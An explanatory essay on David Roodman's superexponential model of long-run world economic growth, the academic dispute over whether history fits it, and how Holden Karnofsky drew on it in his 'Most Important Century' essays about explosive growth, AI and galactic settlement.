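# David Roodman's Growth Model in Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" Series

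## How Roodman modelled 12,000 years of economic growth, to June 2020

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then at the American foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published "The Most Important Century", a series of essays in which he argued that humanity is living through a brief, unstable and possibly decisive period. He drew partly on the work of a colleague, David Roodman, who in June 2020 had fitted a mathematical model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The model's projection reaches infinite output around 2047. Roodman described the work in a technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), and in a plain-language post of the same day, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The paper is dated 15 June 2020, but Roodman did not post it to the preprint server arXiv until May 2026.

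### Exponential and superexponential growth

People discussing economic growth usually assume that it is exponential, meaning that the economy grows at a constant percentage rate and each doubling takes the same time. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles about every 23 years.

In superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises with size. For example, an economy might grow at 1% a year at size 1, 2% at size 2 and 4% at size 4, with the rate always proportional to size. The first doubling would take 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5. The infinite series of doublings would take 100 years in total, at which point the economy would be infinitely large. That date is called a finite-time singularity. No real economy can be infinite, so the equation must stop being true before then.

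The long record of gross world product (GWP, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year) looks superexponential. By Roodman's figures, world output took more than 6,000 years after 10,000 BCE to double. The most recent doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

### From people to ideas to more people

The first well-known attempt to fit such a curve used population. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that a species able to communicate might instead grow faster as it gets larger. Its members can form coalitions, until the population is in effect a single player in a game against nature. So they let the growth rate rise with the number of people. They fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ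 to 1958, and found a growth rate almost exactly proportional to population. The typical error was about 7%. The curve reached infinity at 2026.87 (Friday 13 November 2026), give or take five and a half years.

The choice of date was at least partly a joke. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, points to the 1960 paper's closing discussion, where von Foerster and his co-authors propose a "peoplo-stat", a social control on family size, and plainly do not expect the singularity to arrive. It did not arrive, and TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put world population at about 8.3 billion.

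A curve that fits two thousand years of population totals can be wrong about the current growth rate for a long time before the error shows in the totals. According to Bradshaw (2026), the growth rate had begun a consistent decline by 1962 as population rose, the reverse of what the 1960 equation assumed. Yet the formula gives about 4.7 billion people for 1987, close to the actual 5.0 billion, and that year Stuart Umpleby published a piece in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". By 2019 the formula required well over 20 billion people, while the actual population was 7.6 billion.

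The economist Michael Kremer gave the curve a firmer economic basis in 1993. More people means more inventors, and everyone can use an invention at once. Where most people live near subsistence, a better technique mostly feeds more people, who then produce further ideas. If income per person stays fixed, growth depends only on population, and the equation has the same form as the one from 1960. Kremer tested this on population estimates reaching back a million years, predicting growth in each period from the population at its start. Roodman reports that, on data up to 1960, Kremer found that the growth rate rose with roughly the 1.2 power of population.

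### The equation

Roodman moved the same idea from population to output, which he thought a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. The core of the model is one line, with Y for GWP:

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

The constant s sets the overall pace of growth. The exponent B, the scale effect, measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. Growth is exponential if B is zero and superexponential if B is above zero. With Roodman's estimate of about 0.55, the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold.

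The date of the singularity follows in a few steps. The line above means that Y changes at the rate s × Y^(1+B). Consider the quantity Y^(−B), which shrinks towards zero as Y grows towards infinity. By the chain rule it falls at a constant rate, B × s per year. It therefore hits zero after Y^(−B) ÷ (B × s) years, and since s × Y^B is just the current growth rate, that is

years to singularity = 1 ÷ (B × current growth rate)

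The toy economy above had B = 1 and growth of 1%, which gives 100 years, as it should.

Roodman then added depreciation and random shocks. Depreciation is a constant percentage loss each year, which lets a small economy shrink instead of taking off. The shocks occur at every instant and make actual history one draw from many possible histories, including some in which the wheel is invented a thousand years earlier. They have lasting effects, because a larger or smaller economy then grows at a different rate. Kremer's method did not handle this consistently, because it added each period's error only at the end. Roodman took the mathematics he needed from option pricing theory. When he tested both methods on simulated histories whose true B he knew, his estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.136 for Kremer's.

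To keep the equation solvable, Roodman had to tie the size of the random shocks to the same exponent B that governs growth. He warned that this could make the model's estimate of how random history has been inaccurate.

### The data

The series has 36 values of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with one per decade after 1950. The first is $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is an estimated population of 4 million multiplied by $400 a year per person. The $400 is the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for subsistence.

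Much of the ancient series is like this. The population figures come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For income per person, Roodman used Maddison's values for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and filled the gaps by assuming income rose and fell with population. Historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the land, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, only because population fell.

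So for most of its length, the GWP series is a population series multiplied by a nearly constant number. Roodman gave the oldest values about a third of the weight of modern ones to reflect their uncertainty. Still, any reason to doubt the ancient population figures is also a reason to doubt the early part of the curve. Alternative estimates are of limited help because, as Roodman notes, scholars have largely copied and adjusted one another's figures.

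### What the fit gave

In the preferred fit, B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which decisively rejects exponential growth. Starting from its actual level in 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the model's possible futures, with a standard error of 8 years on that date. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the singularity merely possible, but the estimated chance of never reaching it was around 1 in 10^69.

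Roodman ran the model on four versions of the data, with and without three estimates for very early dates reaching back to 1 million BCE, and with figures for either every year or every ten years after 1950.

| Data | Scale effect (B) | Median explosion year | Standard error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 |
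| From 1 million BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 |

Roodman said he mildly preferred the first row. He left out the oldest estimates because human language, and with it the rapid spread of ideas, probably arose only 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. The million-year fit also gives the odd result that early humanity had a 98% chance of never taking off. He used ten-yearly figures because yearly ones pick up booms and recessions, which tend to cancel out and so make growth look less responsive to size than it is over the long run. That is a fair reason, but for the data from 10,000 BCE the choice brings the median forward by 26 years.

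Errors in the ancient numbers matter much less. Roodman cut the earliest values by nearly two thirds, with smaller cuts for later ones, and the median moved to 2050. When he raised them by a similar factor, it moved to 2043.

Roodman also refitted the model to his own data only up to 2000, to compare his series with an older one by the economist Brad De Long that ends in that year. This gave a median explosion year of 2031, compared with 2022 for De Long's series. Adding the next nineteen years of data moved Roodman's median sixteen years later, so the projected explosion was only three years closer in 2019 than in 2000.

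On the fitted curve, GWP should have been growing at about 7% a year in 2019. At that rate, the formula for the time to the singularity gives about 25 years, close to the reported median of 2047. Actual growth that year was 2.9%, which gives about 60 years, or a date around 2080. The 2047 date therefore assumes that growth soon returns to a curve it had already fallen well below.

### Why growth that feeds on itself is unstable

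A good fit alone is a weak reason to take the curve seriously. Roodman put as much effort into showing that ordinary economic theory leads to the curve as he did into fitting it to the data. His example starts with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (skills) and technology, and produces one unit of output a year.

Over a generation, reinvestment raises the stock of each input from 1 to 2. Doubling labour, capital and skills is like building a second copy of the economy, so it doubles output. Doubling technology as well means that the same inputs yield twice as much, so output doubles again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much output to reinvest, so each input gains 4 units instead of 1 and rises from 2 to 6. Tripling every input multiplies output by 3 × 3 = 9, from 4 to 36. One more round would take it to 1,764.

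Technology makes growth accelerate in this model. If technology stays at one unit while the other three inputs grow by reinvestment, output doubles each generation (1, 2, 4, 8), so its growth rate stays constant. Technology differs from the other inputs because a second person can use an idea without taking it away from the first, so a single discovery can raise productivity everywhere.

Robert Solow's growth model of the 1950s, which economics students still learn, uses the same inputs but does not produce explosive growth. Solow let output flow back into capital, but assumed that technology and labour grow at fixed rates that nothing in the economy could alter. Those rates hold the whole system to steady growth. He fixed them because this let him leave open the question of what drives invention, which he could not answer, and because it matched the steady growth of industrial countries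 over the previous century. He also disliked infinities, joking that it is one thing to say that a quantity will eventually pass every limit and another to say that it will pass "any stated bound before Christmas". But his model assumes steady growth rather than explaining it.

In the technical paper, Roodman examined what happens when every input both affects output and depends on it. Growth then stays constant only if the parameters balance exactly; otherwise the system grows ever faster or decays. In one pair of simulations, he gave two economies starting stocks of technology, capital and skills that differed by about a third of one percent. The richer economy grew to infinity, while the other sank into a poverty trap.

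Roodman argues that the instability can persist even if each new idea takes more research to find than the last, because a bigger economy also funds more research. He measured the difficulty with an exponent that is negative when progress makes further progress harder. In his illustrative model, the instability persists unless that exponent is below −9, and American data for 1930 to 2015 suggest a value of about −3.

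This is a strong argument against treating steady growth as the default. It is much weaker as support for a particular date, because it assumes that societies keep reinvesting by fixed rules however rich they become. Population fits this assumption poorly, since richer societies have lately had fewer children. Roodman's illustrative model allows for some of that effect, but he chose its size arbitrarily.

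### Where the model misses

Roodman also tested the model against the data it was fitted to. If the model were right, each new value of GWP should be equally likely to fall at any percentile of the outcomes simulated from the previous value, and a high result should not make another high result more likely. The fits with yearly data failed both tests. The preferred fit passed the first, perhaps only because it has so few data points, and failed the second.

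The model errs in the same direction for several observations in a row. When it is fitted only to data up to 1700 and run forward, its output for 1820 is below the actual figure in 95% of cases. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even when the model was fitted to all the preceding observations. From 1960 onwards, output is low relative to the model's predictions. The industrial revolution was more abrupt than a smoothly accelerating curve allows, and growth since 1960 has been slower and steadier. Robin Hanson had already modelled history in 2000 as a sequence of separate exponential growth modes, and the later dispute over Roodman's fit was largely about whether such breaks are real.

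The model's random term also appears too large. With the fitted values, a typical shock at the 2019 level of output would move growth by about 10 percentage points in a single year, but annual growth stayed between roughly −1% and 7% from 1950 to 2019. Several slow decades are consistent with a model this noisy, which is one reason the slowdown since 1960 did not by itself overturn the fit.

### What Roodman made of infinity

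Roodman offered the exercise as an outside view, a forecast based on past cases rather than the details of the present one. He contrasted it with an inside view he considered reasonable, which suggests world growth of 2.5% a year or less this century. The reasons are that population growth is slowing, income per person in the United States has grown at a steady 1.7% or so a year since 1820, and the fast growth of poorer countries should fade as they catch up. He claimed that each view exposes a weakness in the other, not that the outside view should be preferred.

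Roodman took the prediction of infinity as a sign that the equation was outside the range where it works, and he looked for what it omits. In the equation, inventions spread instantly, but real ones take time. This delay rules out infinity but still permits enormous growth, and Roodman thought artificial intelligence was the most plausible route to it. The equation also omits that people change how much they invest, and in what, when their circumstances change.

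The third omission is natural resources. When Roodman added a stock of resources that renews slowly and that economic activity depletes, the simulated economy took off about a thousand years sooner, used up the resources and collapsed to nothing. He hoped this was unrealistic. But the result showed that a model can reproduce the long acceleration of past growth without predicting endless growth, so the simplest version's absurd prediction of infinite output is no reason to reject all models of this kind.

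Roodman concluded that if the long-run pattern continues, another economic explosion will come, finite but possibly very large. More generally, he concluded that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, and that GWP might spike, plunge or do some of each. He doubted that anyone could know whether the recent slowdown was permanent or a pause of a century or so. He thought the practical lesson for a foundation deciding where to give money was that the range of possible futures is wide, and that the task is to make the bad ones less likely.

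## The dispute over whether history fits the model, 2020 to 2021

Roodman had compared accelerating growth mainly with growth at one constant rate, which 12,000 years of history easily rule out. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (September 2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, compared it with a stronger alternative, that growth might have been slow and irregular for thousands of years and then risen to a new level in a single transition around the Industrial Revolution. He concluded that the evidence supports this account at least as well as steady acceleration. Both accounts include the great rise in growth of recent centuries, so he looked to earlier history for evidence to distinguish them.

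### The record before industry

Much of that record is guesswork. As far as Garfinkel could tell, the population figures Kremer used for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Garfinkel tested the figures anyway, using a model in which the growth rate of population varies with population raised to a power b. This exponent plays the same role as Roodman's scale effect B. He started with the data from 10,000 BCE and added later points one at a time. The estimate of b was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave more weight to data points covering longer periods, b was significantly positive for most of the range, but mainly because of a single point for 10,000 to 5000 BCE, around the start of farming. Without that point, b was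 not significantly positive until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

Once the data include the Industrial Revolution, b comes out positive even if growth never accelerated steadily. Garfinkel imagines a world with no growth before 1700 and constant growth of 2% a year afterwards. The regression gives a b significantly above zero for this world, although its growth rate changed only once. Roodman's decisive rejection of exponential growth is therefore weaker evidence for his curve than it looks, because a single jump in the growth rate would also produce that rejection.

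Garfinkel also used radiocarbon studies, in which archaeologists date remains such as bones and charcoal, count how many fall in each period and correct for the loss of older material. More remains suggest more people. In most of the graphs he examined, population rises steeply for a while, often when intensive farming begins in the region, and then stays flat or declines. In western Europe, for example, the records of ten out of twelve regions show a significant rise when farming arrived and then a fall back to trend. Over the millennia containing these spikes, population grew about as fast as it did from 1 to 1500 CE by the usual estimates, whereas steady acceleration would make growth faster in the later period.

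This evidence has limits. Garfinkel read the growth rates off published graphs and did no statistical analysis of his own. He thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are nearly useless for this question. In *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*, Roe and Hinz (2024) still considered it unclear whether boom and bust is a general feature of early farming.

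*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* reports that populations worldwide grew at about 0.04% a year for most of the last 12,000 years, doubling roughly every 1,700 years. It also reports that societies taking up farming grew no faster than foragers living at the same time. A constant growth rate over such a long period counts against steady acceleration, but also makes it harder to treat farming as the cause of a jump in growth.

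### Roodman's and Christiano's replies

Roodman replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post that Garfinkel had defined the hypothesis too narrowly, as a growth rate proportional to size (B = 1). Any B above zero leads to a singularity, so evidence against B = 1 does not rule out Roodman's own projection, which has B at 0.55. Garfinkel accepted the point. The early data still don't settle the question, because an interval for B from −0.2 to 0.5 includes exponential growth (B = 0) and comes close to Roodman's estimate.

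Roodman also asked what it means to say that a model fits. If someone proposes that population follows a certain curve plus an error, but specifies nothing about the error, then every curve fits, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, because the error can account for any discrepancy. The usual remedy is to check that the errors are independent, as Roodman had done for his own model. Kremer had checked his errors too, but Garfinkel had never stated what result would confirm or refute the hypothesis. Garfinkel agreed, and proposed that with accurate data for 5000 BCE to 1700, b should not be significantly below 0.5.

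The demand is fair, but Roodman's own preferred fit had failed the test for independent errors, as he acknowledged in the exchange, pointing to the unexpectedly high output of 1820. He wrote that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic" and that he put significant weight on the episodes "being entirely behind us". This is a large concession, because if the episodes are over, the long acceleration of the past cannot be used to predict the coming century. But he knew of no simple theory in which the state of the economy determines when the next episode comes, and he doubted that an episodic past made an extreme future less likely.

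The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration more fully. He accepted that the population figures for 1 to 1500 CE are probably too noisy to use, since a 1.5-fold error in the figure for the year 1 could erase the apparent speed-up. But he argued that discarding them mostly leaves people with whatever they believed before. A model with three separate exponential eras has more adjustable parameters and fits the more reliable data after 1500 badly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like two exponentials added together. The arrival of American crops such as maize and potatoes had also given population an unusual boost during those same centuries.

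Garfinkel also had reasons outside the data for believing in a transition. Most prominent economic historians describe such a transition. The Industrial Revolution was also very local. It began in Britain, while China, with roughly 30 times as many people, made little technical progress in the same period, which is odd if population size drives invention.

Some evidence supports the population theory. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, cited Kremer's comparison of five regions that had long been isolated from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, as the theory predicts. But five cases are few, and Eurasia may also have led because it had better plants and animals to domesticate. Davidson concluded that the feedback between people and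 ideas probably mattered a great deal, but that important structural changes also happened around the Industrial Revolution.

Christiano's forecast from the historical record was only "maybe, maybe not", but he thought even that was a big change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past.

### Hanson's growth modes

Even if history divides into separate eras, growth may not stay steady in the future. The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, first written in 1998 and revised in 2000, models two million years of world output as a succession of growth modes. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and will eventually double every 6.3 years under industry.

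To join an old mode x to a new mode y, Hanson used the formula

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1, the two modes add up. A large a makes the switch abrupt, and an a near zero makes it very gradual. The fit gave a = 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. The industrial transition is so gradual in this model that the new mode overtakes the old one only in 2020. Hanson used this to explain why output was then doubling about every 15 years instead of every 6.3.

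Hanson then asked what would happen if the next mode brought a similar speed-up. Farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. He also compared hunting with the earlier growth of the largest animal brains, which had doubled every 34 million years, and got a ratio of about 150. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks. In the final version, he wrote that the doubling time might fall to roughly two weeks or less within the next century.

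These numbers agree closely, but they rest on very few cases. Brain size is not economic output, as Hanson acknowledged, so the economic record contains only two transitions. The result also depends on how the modes combine. When Hanson fitted the same data with a sum of four exponentials, the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. The date of the next mode is even less certain. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming had, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other assumptions gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

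Hanson acknowledged the weakness, writing in the final abstract that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he described the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras as "pretty poor". Recent growth is a problem for Hanson's model as well as Roodman's. Under Hanson's model, the economy should have been moving towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of nearly 12% a year. But the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, longer than the 15 Hanson had given as the current pace.

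Garfinkel agreed that the episodic view leaves room for another jump. Growth has already jumped twice, and he thought a neutral estimate would put the chance of at least one more above 50%. That estimate doesn't specify when, and the chance of a jump this century depends on whether one counts in years or in doublings of output. Two jumps in 12,000 years make another in any given century unlikely. Christiano preferred to count in doublings, which makes a jump this century much more likely, because a century at the recent pace contains about five doublings, while the first doubling after 10,000 BCE took more than 6,000 years. Two jumps are too few to show which way of counting is right.

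### The broken population loop

Even if growth did accelerate smoothly for millennia, the cause may have stopped operating. The blogger Scott Alexander made this objection in a 2019 essay, arguing that the trend towards a singularity ended in 1960. Once people began having fewer children than they could afford, he argued, extra output went into higher incomes and machines such as tractors, which cannot invent things, instead of supporting more inventors.

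Davidson developed the objection in his 2021 report. He calls an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. For most of history, labour, capital and technology were all accumulable, and their combined effect was strong enough to make growth accelerate. That changed with the demographic transition, after which richer societies have fewer children. From about 1880, more output in the richest economies raised incomes rather than population. Growth per person in those economies has since stayed at about 2% a year.

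A semi-endogenous growth model can account for both periods. In such a model, research drives technology but ideas get harder to find. A simple version is

growth rate of technology = k × researchers ÷ technology^β

where k is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n. Technology then settles at a growth rate of n ÷ β, because at that rate the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. This roughly describes the last century, when ever more researchers produced merely steady growth. Now suppose that better technology feeds more people, some of whom do research. If their number rises faster than technology^β, the fraction gets larger as technology advances, and growth accelerates as it did before 1880.

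Davidson assigned a probability of about 75% to this kind of explanation for modern growth. Because the United Nations expects population growth to slow this century, the same models imply that income growth will slow too. He thought it less likely that acceleration had ended simply because ideas became much harder to find, since in several growth models acceleration would have continued through the twentieth century if population had kept responding to output.

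Artificial intelligence could restore the loop. If AI systems could replace human workers, including researchers, then output could fund more of these systems, which would produce more ideas and more output. Alexander and Davidson both made this point, which gives Roodman's equation a possible future use. But the equation cannot forecast when AI will arrive, because it describes growth while the loop is working, and someone would first have to build the AI that restarts it. Predicting advanced AI in the 2040s because the curve rises steeply then would therefore be circular.

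### How much later the dates become

Davidson also worked out how much the model's dates are affected by the gap between its current growth rate and actual growth. The model's median growth rate for 2020 was 7%, while world growth had averaged about 3.5% over the previous twenty years and frontier economies were growing at about 2%. The gap arises because the model does not directly account for recent growth, and it does not depend on any theory of population.

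Moving from 2% to 7% takes 1.8 doublings of the growth rate. Another 1.8 doublings bring it to 24%, close to the 30% a year at which Davidson defined growth as explosive. By starting at 7% instead of the frontier's 2%, the model therefore skips about half of the doublings on the way to explosive growth, and these are the slower ones. By the simple formula for the time to the singularity, growth would take about 65 years to rise from 2% to 7% and only 18 more to reach 24%.

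Davidson reran the model with its 2020 growth rate set to the lower figures. The table compares his results with singularity dates from the simple formula, counted from 2019 with B = 0.55. Davidson did not calculate those dates, and the formula leaves out random shocks and depreciation.

| Growth rate in 2020 | Singularity (simplified calculation) | Median year of 30% growth (simulations) |
|---|---|---|
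| 7%, the model's own median | 2045 | 2043 |
| 3.5%, recent world average | 2071 | about 2075 |
| 2%, frontier economies | 2110 | 2110 or later |

The columns come from different methods, so the simplified singularity can fall before the simulated date for 30% growth. Across the columns, starting from actual world growth delays the dates by about 30 years, and starting from frontier growth delays them by 65 or more.

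Davidson called his adjustments "hacky". For the 2% case, one method gave 2110 and another gave dates between 2120 and 2140. He did not claim the adjustments improved the model, since they would overcorrect if recent growth has been unusually slow. But he trusted them more than the original model as an outside view. They leave explosive growth this century possible but remove most of the reason to expect it by the 2040s.

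### Karnofsky's fallback

Karnofsky responded to the dispute in *A note on historical economic growth*, published on his blog Cold Takes in 2021. His best guess was that past data are a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth, but he was far from confident. If better data overturned the fit, he would rely on Hanson's modes and on growth theory, and his case would be somewhat weaker. Even then, he expected a replacement projection to show a good chance of explosive growth this century.

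Hanson's modes cannot support that strong a conclusion. Karnofsky saw no very strong reason to expect them to follow a regular pattern. Hanson's series also relies on many of the same ancient population estimates as Kremer's and Roodman's, so data good enough to overturn Roodman's fit might overturn Hanson's too. The looser point, that growth has changed pace drastically before, still holds. Karnofsky needed it to answer readers who would demand exceptional evidence for any forecast that departs from steady growth, and a history of jumps works nearly as well for that purpose as a history of acceleration.

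Growth theory is the stronger part of the fallback, because it does not depend on ancient data. Most of the standard models Karnofsky took from Davidson's report imply explosive growth if machines take over both research and the production of goods. Even so, Davidson said only that the probability of explosive growth this century was above 10%. He put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time at more than 30%, and the chance that such AI would then produce explosive growth at more than one in three. A few essential tasks that nobody can automate might prevent it. Karnofsky could therefore give up Roodman's curve and still argue that explosive growth is possible, but he would have to rely on forecasts of AI to expect it this century.

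## What Karnofsky argued about the present, July and August 2021

Three essays early in Karnofsky's series explain why he thought the present was an unusual time. They rely on Roodman's model less than its dramatic end date might suggest, and the opening essay does not use it at all.

### An empty galaxy

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky argued that humanity might start spreading through the galaxy this century. He envisioned advanced AI driving a burst of productivity that would quickly bring technology close to its limits. Spacecraft could then build lasting settlements around other stars, with room for huge numbers of people or "digital people" (detailed computer simulations of people). He did not claim that any of this would be good, and he raised the possibility of value lock-in, in which whoever directs the expansion fixes the settlements' rulers and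 values for billions of years.

On this view, people alive today are living at the start of the period, short relative to the galaxy's history, when the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to populated. Karnofsky granted that this sounds like a delusion of grandeur and wrote that the thought had kept him sceptical for many years, but he argued that the alternatives are strange too.

He called one alternative the conservative view. Its holders agree that humanity will settle the galaxy, but expect this to take 500 years, or even 100,000 years in which civilisations repeatedly fall and rise. On a chart that covers billions of years, either delay would be less than a pixel wide. People alive today would still be among the earliest people who will ever live.

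On the sceptical view, humanity never expands across the galaxy. Settling other planets may be impossible, or the settlements may not last. People may decide against it or destroy themselves before they can try. An alien species may get there first, or may already be here and hiding. The world may be a simulation. Karnofsky gave these possibilities a combined probability of more than 50%, but he found it strange to be nearly certain that expansion won't happen. Ruling it out for a species that built its first computers and spacecraft within the last century would take great confidence about the limits of technology, or about human choices over the next 100,000 years.

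The Fermi paradox adds to the puzzle. If expansion across the galaxy is feasible, another species could have started from any of hundreds of billions of stars over more than 13 billion years, yet astronomers see no sign of one. Karnofsky favoured the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would mean that humanity has already taken the least likely steps towards a galactic civilisation. He said that signs of intelligent life elsewhere would change his mind considerably, because whatever had stopped those species from spreading would probably stop humanity too.

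Karnofsky mentions Roodman in this essay only in a footnote. He thanks Roodman for the point that it would also be strange if nobody could ever reproduce a human mind on a computer, since brains would then need some special property that no machine could copy.

The argument removes one reason for rejecting Karnofsky's view, since the alternatives are strange too, but it gives no reason to prefer his date. On a chart where 100,000 years is too short to see, this century looks the same as any of the next thousand. *The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's Most Important Century*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Karnofsky named his series after a single century yet treats a wait of 100,000 years as the same as his own view "in the scheme of things". Karnofsky did concede that the conservative view is less urgent for people alive now. To argue for this century in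 particular, and not just the wider era, he needed a reason to think that the change could come quickly.

### Copying minds

Karnofsky supplied a mechanism in *The Duplicator*, published on 20 July 2021. He imagined a machine, borrowed from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, that instantly copies a person. Unlike a clone, the copy starts as an adult with the original's memories and skills. A biologist with more ideas than she can pursue could copy herself and pursue them all, and some of the copies could retrain as physicists or chemists.

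The larger effect is on growth. More ideas once led to more output, which supported more people, who had more ideas, until the demographic transition broke this loop. Raising a child takes years of a parent's time as well as money, so extra income does not automatically lead to more people. A machine that copies adults for a price would restore the loop, because extra output could again pay for more people.

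Karnofsky gave a numerical example. A hundred people produce 100 units of output, it takes 10 units to make one new copy of a person, and the hundred people have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5% a year. In the second year there are 110 people, each producing 1.05 units, for a total of 115.5. If ideas keep pace with the number of people, output grows by 15.5% between the first and second years, by 33% between the ninth and tenth, and by 97% between the fourteenth and fifteenth. The numbers soon became too large for his spreadsheet. In a comparison version where population grew at a constant rate, that took about a thousand years.

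Karnofsky acknowledged in a footnote that the example leaves out the fact that ideas get harder to find. The machine stands in for digital people, or for AI able to do what human researchers do. He thought either would have the same effect and would be possible to build.

Karnofsky used Roodman's work as evidence that the loop had operated in the past, since the growth of the last 5,000 years seemed to fit it reasonably well. He also took from it a rough idea of the loop's speed. If the machine restored the old pattern of acceleration, Roodman's projection "loosely implies" infinite output sometime in the next century. Karnofsky read this to mean that the economy might double every year or every month until it ran into physical limits.

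That forecast is conditional, and its date does not apply to the real world. If someone restarted the loop in 2090, the explosion would come after 2090, however well the curve fitted the past. The essay explains how growth could become explosive but does not estimate when anyone will be able to copy minds.

### Why growth at today's pace must end

In *This Can't Go On*, published on 3 August 2021, Karnofsky showed two charts of the world economy, drawn from the same historical data. The chart that starts in 1950 is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, on which equal percentage changes have equal height, and a dotted line continues it at the same slope. The chart that starts in 5000 BC is jagged and gets steeper until it is nearly vertical at the end, and several dotted lines continue it in different directions.

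Karnofsky called the longer chart the whole story and the shorter one "a tiny slice of it". The longer chart shows that growth of a few percent a year is at most a couple of centuries old. Whether it is also the better guide to the future depends on what caused the earlier acceleration. If the demographic transition ended the process that drove that acceleration, a forecaster has some reason to give more weight to the years since then.

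His reason for thinking that today's growth cannot last is separate from the shape of either chart. It is a piece of arithmetic:

1. Growth of 2% a year doubles the economy about every 35 years. Karnofsky chose 2% as a fair figure for the richest economies and a cautious one for the world.
2. After 8,200 years, output would be 1.02^8200 times today's level, or about 3 × 10^70 times.
3. A high estimate of the galaxy's mass is 4.5 trillion times that of the Sun. Dividing it by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind, gives about 5 × 10^69 atoms, which is fewer than 10^70.
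4. Because nothing travels faster than light, people could not bring in matter from beyond the galaxy in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's entire world economy.

Karnofsky adapted this from a post on Overcoming Bias. In *Limits to growth*, Hanson (2009) had used a faster pace, with output doubling every 15 years for 10,000 years. Each atom would then have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living, according to Hanson's figures as quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*.

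The exact number of atoms hardly matters. If the galaxy held a million times as many, growth at 2% could continue for only about another 700 years. The growth rate matters much more. The time that any steady rate takes to reach the same total is

years = log(3 × 10^70) ÷ log(1 + annual growth rate)

| Pace of growth | Years until output is 3 × 10^70 times today's |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | 8,200 |
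| 3% a year | 5,500 |
| 30% a year | 620 |
| Doubling every year | 234 |
| Doubling every month | 19.5 |

Karnofsky rounded the last two up, to at most 250 years and at most 20. He also cited an energy calculation that gives an earlier limit. If energy use grows by 2.3% a year, it rises tenfold each century and equals the output of all the galaxy's stars within 2,500 years.

The argument assumes that economic value stays tied to matter or energy in some way, which critics dispute. Karnofsky allowed that people might one day support several of today's world economies on each atom, but he thought this would need a transformation far beyond anything in history and would not bet on it.

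Karnofsky used the same limit to argue that this is likely to be one of the roughly 80 fastest-growing centuries of all time. A century of 2% growth multiplies output about sevenfold, and 82 such centuries in a row multiply it by 3 × 10^70. So no more than about 82 future centuries can match the present one, and the only past century he counted as comparable was the twentieth. He noted that more fast centuries would be possible if output repeatedly collapsed and grew back.

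### Stagnation, explosion or collapse

Karnofsky described three possibilities for what could follow if steady growth must end. In stagnation, people run out of new discoveries and resources, and growth gradually stops. In an explosion, growth speeds up until the economy reaches the limits of what is physically possible. In a collapse, a catastrophe ends civilisation or leaves it unable to regain today's rate of growth.

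Roodman's extrapolation supports only the explosion. The case for eventual stagnation comes from the atom limit, and Karnofsky acknowledged that nothing in the charts suggests a collapse. For the possibility of collapse, he relied on *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks natural disasters such as asteroid strikes are unlikely to cause one but takes seriously the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and advanced AI. In one of Roodman's own variants, the simulated economy collapsed after using up its natural resources, but Karnofsky used only the basic projection.

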